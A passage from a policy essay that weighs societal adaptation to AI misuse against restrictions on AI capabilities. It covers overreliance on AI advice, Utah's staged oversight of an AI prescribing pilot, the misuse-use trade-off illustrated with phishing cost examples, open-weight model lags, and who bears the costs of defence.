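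Changing how people receive the advice looks more promising. Liu and colleagues report an experiment by Buçinca and others with 199 participants, some of whom used interfaces that forced them to think before accepting an AI recommendation. An interface can do this, for instance, by asking for the user's own answer first. Participants who used these interfaces accepted less bad advice than those who saw the recommendation with just an explanation. They also liked the interfaces less, and a hospital may switch off a feature that its staff find annoying.

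Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define overreliance as relying on a language model beyond what its abilities warrant. They point out that people can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. An interface that made users reject everything would eliminate overreliance but make the AI useless, so a trial should record how often people accept correct advice as well as how often they accept wrong advice. Ibrahim and colleagues also used three language models to classify 1,339 reported AI incidents and found that the number involving overreliance had grown as AI spread. However, the count leaves out errors that people caught, so we can't tell from it whether human checks have become better or worse.

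A single experiment also can't show what happens after months of the same work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review research on automation and argue that overseeing AI makes people worse at it. Users who must approve one action after another stop paying attention to what they approve, and those who leave a task to AI gradually lose the skill they need to spot its errors. Experienced programmers, for example, may assume that an AI agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes a few tests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding deliberate pauses, rotating staff and giving people regular practice without AI. This is a position paper, and the remedies still need to be tested, preferably in trials lasting several months.

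Evidence from outside AI suggests that short courses would not be enough. Liu and colleagues cite an analysis of 37 studies of workplace training meant to help people cope with stress and disruption. The average benefit was small soon after the training, at 0.26 standard deviations, and was 0.07 at later follow-ups.

### Utah's staged checks

The rollout of an AI system can itself provide some of this evidence. In October 2026, Utah added three AI health pilots, covering acne prescriptions, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). In the acne pilot, Nolla Health's AI system can issue a patient's first prescription without a doctor's visit. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the pilot will last a year and cover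 only treatments applied to the skin.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes how doctors check the system in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before the patient receives it. For patients 101 to 500, doctors review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample. This lets the state learn about the system while mistakes are still easy to catch, without having to pay for full supervision forever.

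The number of patients reviewed limits what the company can learn. If doctors find no serious error among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients without an error, the limit falls to about 0.6%, which would still mean 600 serious errors among 100,000 patients. Weekly samples add information more slowly. If doctors check 5% of prescriptions, they will miss any particular mistake 19 times out of 20. These figures hold only if doctors spot every error in the cases they review, which approval fatigue makes less likely. If the company updates its model, the earlier results may no longer apply.

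The checks alone don't show whether the AI prescribes better or worse than doctors. To find out, Utah would need to compare the AI's patients with similar people who saw a doctor, ideally by assigning willing patients at random. It would also have to count people who would otherwise have gone without treatment, since cheaper access is one of the benefits Utah might lose by requiring more supervision.

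Acne cream is a sensible place to start because most mistakes are easy to put right, but the same approach would be dangerous where the first serious error could be a catastrophe. A larger trial would not necessarily help. Suppose 100 regions each face a 1% chance a year of a devastating attack on their power grid, and half of them adopt a measure that halves the risk. After ten years, we would expect five attacks in the unprotected regions and two or three in the others, and a difference that small could easily arise by chance. The attackers would probably also have changed their methods by then. A region can test parts of its protection directly, for instance by cutting a hospital's mains supply in a planned exercise to check that its generators start, but it would still have to estimate how often attacks will happen and whether attackers would disable the generators first.

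## Weighing adaptation against restrictions on AI capabilities

Companies would need less protection from criminals if criminals couldn't get AI tools that write convincing messages and find software flaws. But honest people use the same tools to write marketing emails and repair their own software. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) argues that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones, and calls this the misuse-use trade-off.

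They combine two ratios to judge a restriction. The value ratio is the harm from misuse (*H*) divided by the value of legitimate use (*V*). The targetedness ratio is the percentage by which the restriction cuts the harm (*h*) divided by the percentage by which it cuts the value (*v*). Their prose turns this second ratio upside down, but their formula has it this way round. Multiplying the two gives the harm averted for each dollar of benefit lost:

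harm averted ÷ benefit lost = (*H* ÷ *V*) × (*h* ÷ *v*)

Suppose that misuse of a model causes $6 million of harm a year and legitimate use is worth $20 million, giving a value ratio of 0.3. A restriction that cuts the harm by 40% and legitimate use by 5% has a targetedness ratio of 8. Multiplying the two ratios gives 2.4, so the restriction averts $2.40 of harm for every dollar of benefit lost. A less targeted restriction that cut both by 40% would avert only 30 cents of harm per dollar lost.

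Anderljung and Hazell expect measures closer to the harm to be better targeted, because the people applying them know more about the situation. For instance, a developer often can't tell whether a question about breaking into a network comes from a criminal or from someone paid to test its security. They still favour restricting capabilities when other measures are not effective enough, the potential harm is large, and a well-targeted restriction exists.

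### Adding a restriction to the phishing example

The hypothetical company from earlier loses $6 million a year to phishing and can halve this with a recovery system that costs $2 million a year. Now suppose the developer of the AI model the criminals use starts checking customers' identities and blocking suspicious requests. This restriction cuts harmful uses by 40% and saves $2.4 million a year. It costs $1.4 million, made up of $1 million in lost benefits and $0.4 million in enforcement. A real restriction would affect many companies, so these figures are one company's share.

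| Package ($ million a year) | Harm that remains | Harm averted | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction only | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Recovery system only | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 1.8 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 0.8 |

The two measures are equally good alone, but adopting either one makes the other not worth its cost. Once the recovery system is in place, the restriction saves only $1.2 million and costs $1.4 million. If the restriction comes first, the recovery system saves $1.8 million and costs $2 million. An evaluator who takes existing measures for granted could therefore reject a good option only because the other was adopted first.

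If the recovery system takes six months to install, a restriction for just those six months would save $1.2 million and cost $0.7 million, a net gain of $0.5 million. The developer should lift the restriction once the system is installed. There is no net gain if starting and stopping the restriction adds one-off costs of $0.5 million or more.

Some restrictions make defences more useful. Phishing messages look much like marketing emails, so blocking models from writing them would also hurt honest customers. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers instead keep advanced models on their own servers, log suspicious requests and investigate customers who make them repeatedly. This would barely affect most customers and would help the police trace criminals.

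### How long a restriction can work

Two of the three reasons Bernardi and colleagues give for why restrictions are not enough are that restrictions also prevent beneficial uses and that more and more people can afford to build capable systems. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least an estimated $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required.

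The remaining reason is that safeguards fail. Some developers release models without them, and small teams can cheaply remove safeguards from models they download. Models can also leak, as Meta's Llama did a week after the company made it available to researchers.

Bernardi and colleagues still consider restrictions crucial and worry that readers will take the case for adaptation as a call to de-emphasise them. They warn that adaptation does not guarantee safety and should not leave developers free to release risky systems.

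The cost problem is worse for restrictions on a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, than for restrictions on the most advanced systems of the day. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner draws this distinction in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The most advanced systems need ever larger computing clusters, so governments can keep track of who builds them, but a fixed ability gets cheaper to develop every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until the authorities had to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium.

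Recent measurements suggest that a restriction on a given capability would work for only months before open-weight models catch up. Casper and Mindermann estimate a lag of 3 to 12 months, though it varies by capability. The UK's AI Security Institute measured the lag for cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (2026). GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier, at a little over half the cost. In 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

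Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, puts the lag of open models behind closed ones at 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. For general capability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with about three months in its October 2025 estimate. The lag is short, but not clearly shrinking on every measure. AISI cautions that its results cover only cyber capabilities and don't show how soon open models will match the big jump that closed models made in April 2026.

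In the phishing example, suppose that criminals can switch to an equally good open-weight model after six months. From then on, the restriction prevents no further losses, but honest customers still pay for it. Over the full year, it saves $1.2 million and costs $1.4 million. Unless the developer lifts it in time, a measure that seemed to be worth $1 million a year loses $200,000.

### Whether defenders can use the time

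A few months' delay is valuable only if defenders use it to prepare. Toner calls the time between the first clear forecast of a dangerous capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Better forecasts make the buffer start earlier, and modest restrictions make it end later. During the buffer, governments could help power grid operators improve their security, pay for new defensive tools built on the best models, screen DNA orders and stockpile protective equipment. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend releasing new models gradually to give defenders time to prepare.

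A buffer that begins with a forecast can be longer than the open-weight lag, which begins only when a closed model is released. In 2025, Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens. In July 2026, Casper and Mindermann reported that developers were only then about to release open-weight models with comparable biological abilities. But a long buffer helps a country only if it uses the time to prepare. Australia, for example, still had no DNA-screening rule when Gandhi and colleagues assessed the country.

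The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on resilience and less on delay. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that limiting who has AI relies on a single barrier, which could fail all at once if someone found a much cheaper way to train models. Good defences work whichever model an attacker uses, and screening DNA orders also stops terrorists who use no AI. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools for finding software flaws stayed freely available, and software companies became safer from them by using the tools themselves. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software because it could help criminals, but it later gave up, and encryption now protects online banking.

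Their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, adds that restrictions could create new dangers. If restrictions left a few companies supplying everyone's AI, a flaw in one model would expose all the products built on it, much as flaws in Windows let worms spread between computers in the 2000s. Restrictions would also leave fewer researchers with the access they need to study safety.

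The main weakness in this case is that defenders may adapt more slowly than attackers. *AI as Normal Technology* itself argues that organisations take decades to make good use of new technology, and notes that electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures. Hospitals may be just as slow to adopt AI for defence, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers don't have to reorganise a hospital before they can use it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) quotes Henry Papadatos of the research organisation SaferAI, who says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. But the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself during a security breach, which might have been harder without such models.

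How long a defence takes depends on what people have to do. AI systems can write a software patch in under an hour, but users still have to install it, and that delay is becoming more dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Measures that involve buildings or new habits take even longer. The trial at UC San Diego Health took eight months just to test whether phishing training worked, which is longer than AISI's estimate of the whole lag.

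In practice, Kapoor and Narayanan's position is close to Toner's. They accept that limiting access to the best models might help in the short run, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. They also explain that governments neglect resilience because it needs laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. This is a reason to attach a plan and a budget for resilience to any delay, since without them a six-month restriction may only postpone the harm by six months.

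### Losses that nobody can reverse

The phishing calculation is for losses that recur as a running cost. With 300 breaches a year, good and bad years roughly even out, and the company survives to benefit from its savings. A permanent loss can't be offset by better years later. Suppose a company expects to earn $10 million a year for another 20 years, but faces a 1% chance this year of an attack that would permanently close it. An evaluator who counts only one year's income puts the expected loss at $100,000. Counting all 20 years gives $2 million, which would justify spending $1 million on a measure that removed the risk.

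Even the corrected average leaves out the value of being able to change one's mind. A developer that holds back a model's weights can still release them later, but it can't take them back once they are out. Suppose that a release would bring $100 million of benefits in its first year and $300 million afterwards, with a 10% chance that the model turns out to enable attacks costing $2 billion. Releasing it now has a positive expected value of $200 million. But if a year of testing would reveal the danger, waiting has an expected value of $270 million, because the developer loses the first year's benefits but has a 90% chance of finding the model safe and gaining the later $300 million. This advantage would largely disappear if another developer released an equally dangerous model in the meantime, which the current lags make likely. Waiting may therefore only work if the main developers agree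 to it.

These losses are the best argument for preventing some harms at source. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of nuclear weapons, which destroy too much too quickly for defence or recovery to be enough, so states try to limit who gets them. An engineered pathogen might similarly spread before anyone could make a vaccine. Casper and Mindermann think a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years.

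Harm can also be prevented at source without restricting AI. In 2021, two researchers altered a drug-discovery model to look for poisons, and within hours it had listed more than 40,000 of them on a 2015 MacBook. The model would have been hard to keep from others because it was built from public data and software. Anderljung and Hazell conclude that controls on ingredients and on companies that make chemicals to order probably matter more in this case. Such controls count as adaptation under Bernardi and colleagues' definitions because they make harmful use more difficult without changing the AI.

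There is no such physical bottleneck if the danger comes from an AI system that people can no longer control. Toner excludes this case from the argument for adaptation because people have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. Restrictions are also more practical here, at least at first, because the most advanced systems need enormous computing clusters. Toner is pessimistic about adaptation too if AI progress is so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years.

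Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate such risks well enough to use in cost-benefit calculations. There is no set of similar past events to count, and experts' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. If an attack would cost $1 trillion, a probability of one in 1,000 justifies spending up to $1 billion to prevent it, but one in 100,000 justifies only $10 million. They prefer measures that help however AI turns out, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They concede that some of their favoured measures, including open model releases, might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They say governments should pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course.

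They also warn that restrictions can be hard to undo, because a government that controls which models people may publish could keep that power and apply it to later technologies. This risk is real, and it is a good reason to give restrictions an end date. But deaths from a pandemic are permanent, while courts and governments can lift a bad restriction, as they did with the US limits on encryption.

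### Who pays

Restrictions burden AI companies and their honest customers. Kapoor and Narayanan object that the companies are not directly responsible for what criminals do, but the victims are even less responsible, and adaptation often leaves them to pay. For example, a hospital has to buy its own backup generator, and people who lose their savings to criminals bear the loss unless someone compensates them. Mitchell and colleagues find that when the defence is human approval of AI decisions, the burden falls almost entirely on users, who mostly lack the tools to review those decisions well.

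The law can move these costs to whoever is best able to prevent the harm. Anderljung and Hazell cite a US rule under which credit-card holders can challenge unauthorised charges above $50. Card companies bear most of the remaining loss, which gives them a reason to invest in security. A similar rule could make AI companies pay for some of the fraud committed with their models. It would work better for models on a company's own servers, where the company can monitor customers, than for open-weight models. For those, the only sure way for a company to avoid paying would be not to release them.

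AI incidents in one country can also spread to others. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, argues that resilience can therefore be a national advantage. The first country to develop very advanced AI will not necessarily gain the most from it, since accidents, misuse and unrest will use up some of the benefits. In one of the paper's illustrations, a country that starts later but has 5% lower costs from such problems eventually overtakes the leader.

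Suppose, for example, that AI brings each country $100 billion a year in benefits and causes the leader $90 billion a year in damage. The leader gains $10 billion a year, while a more resilient country with 5% less damage gains $14.5 billion. If the second country starts three years late, its total gains match the leader's a little under ten years after the leader started. But if the leader's damage is only $10 billion a year, catching up takes 543 years. Resilience therefore determines which country comes out ahead only if AI does nearly as much harm as good, or more. Even in the first case, the second country loses its advantage if its extra resilience costs $4.5 billion a year or more.

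Jackson's argument gives governments a selfish reason to pay for resilience. A country that restricts AI may lose benefits that its rivals keep, but one that protects its hospitals and power grid gains even if no other country does the same. Jackson deliberately leaves out extinction and how costs are shared within a country. A country could therefore be better off by Jackson's measure even if its AI companies took most of the gains and its hospitals paid for most of the protection.
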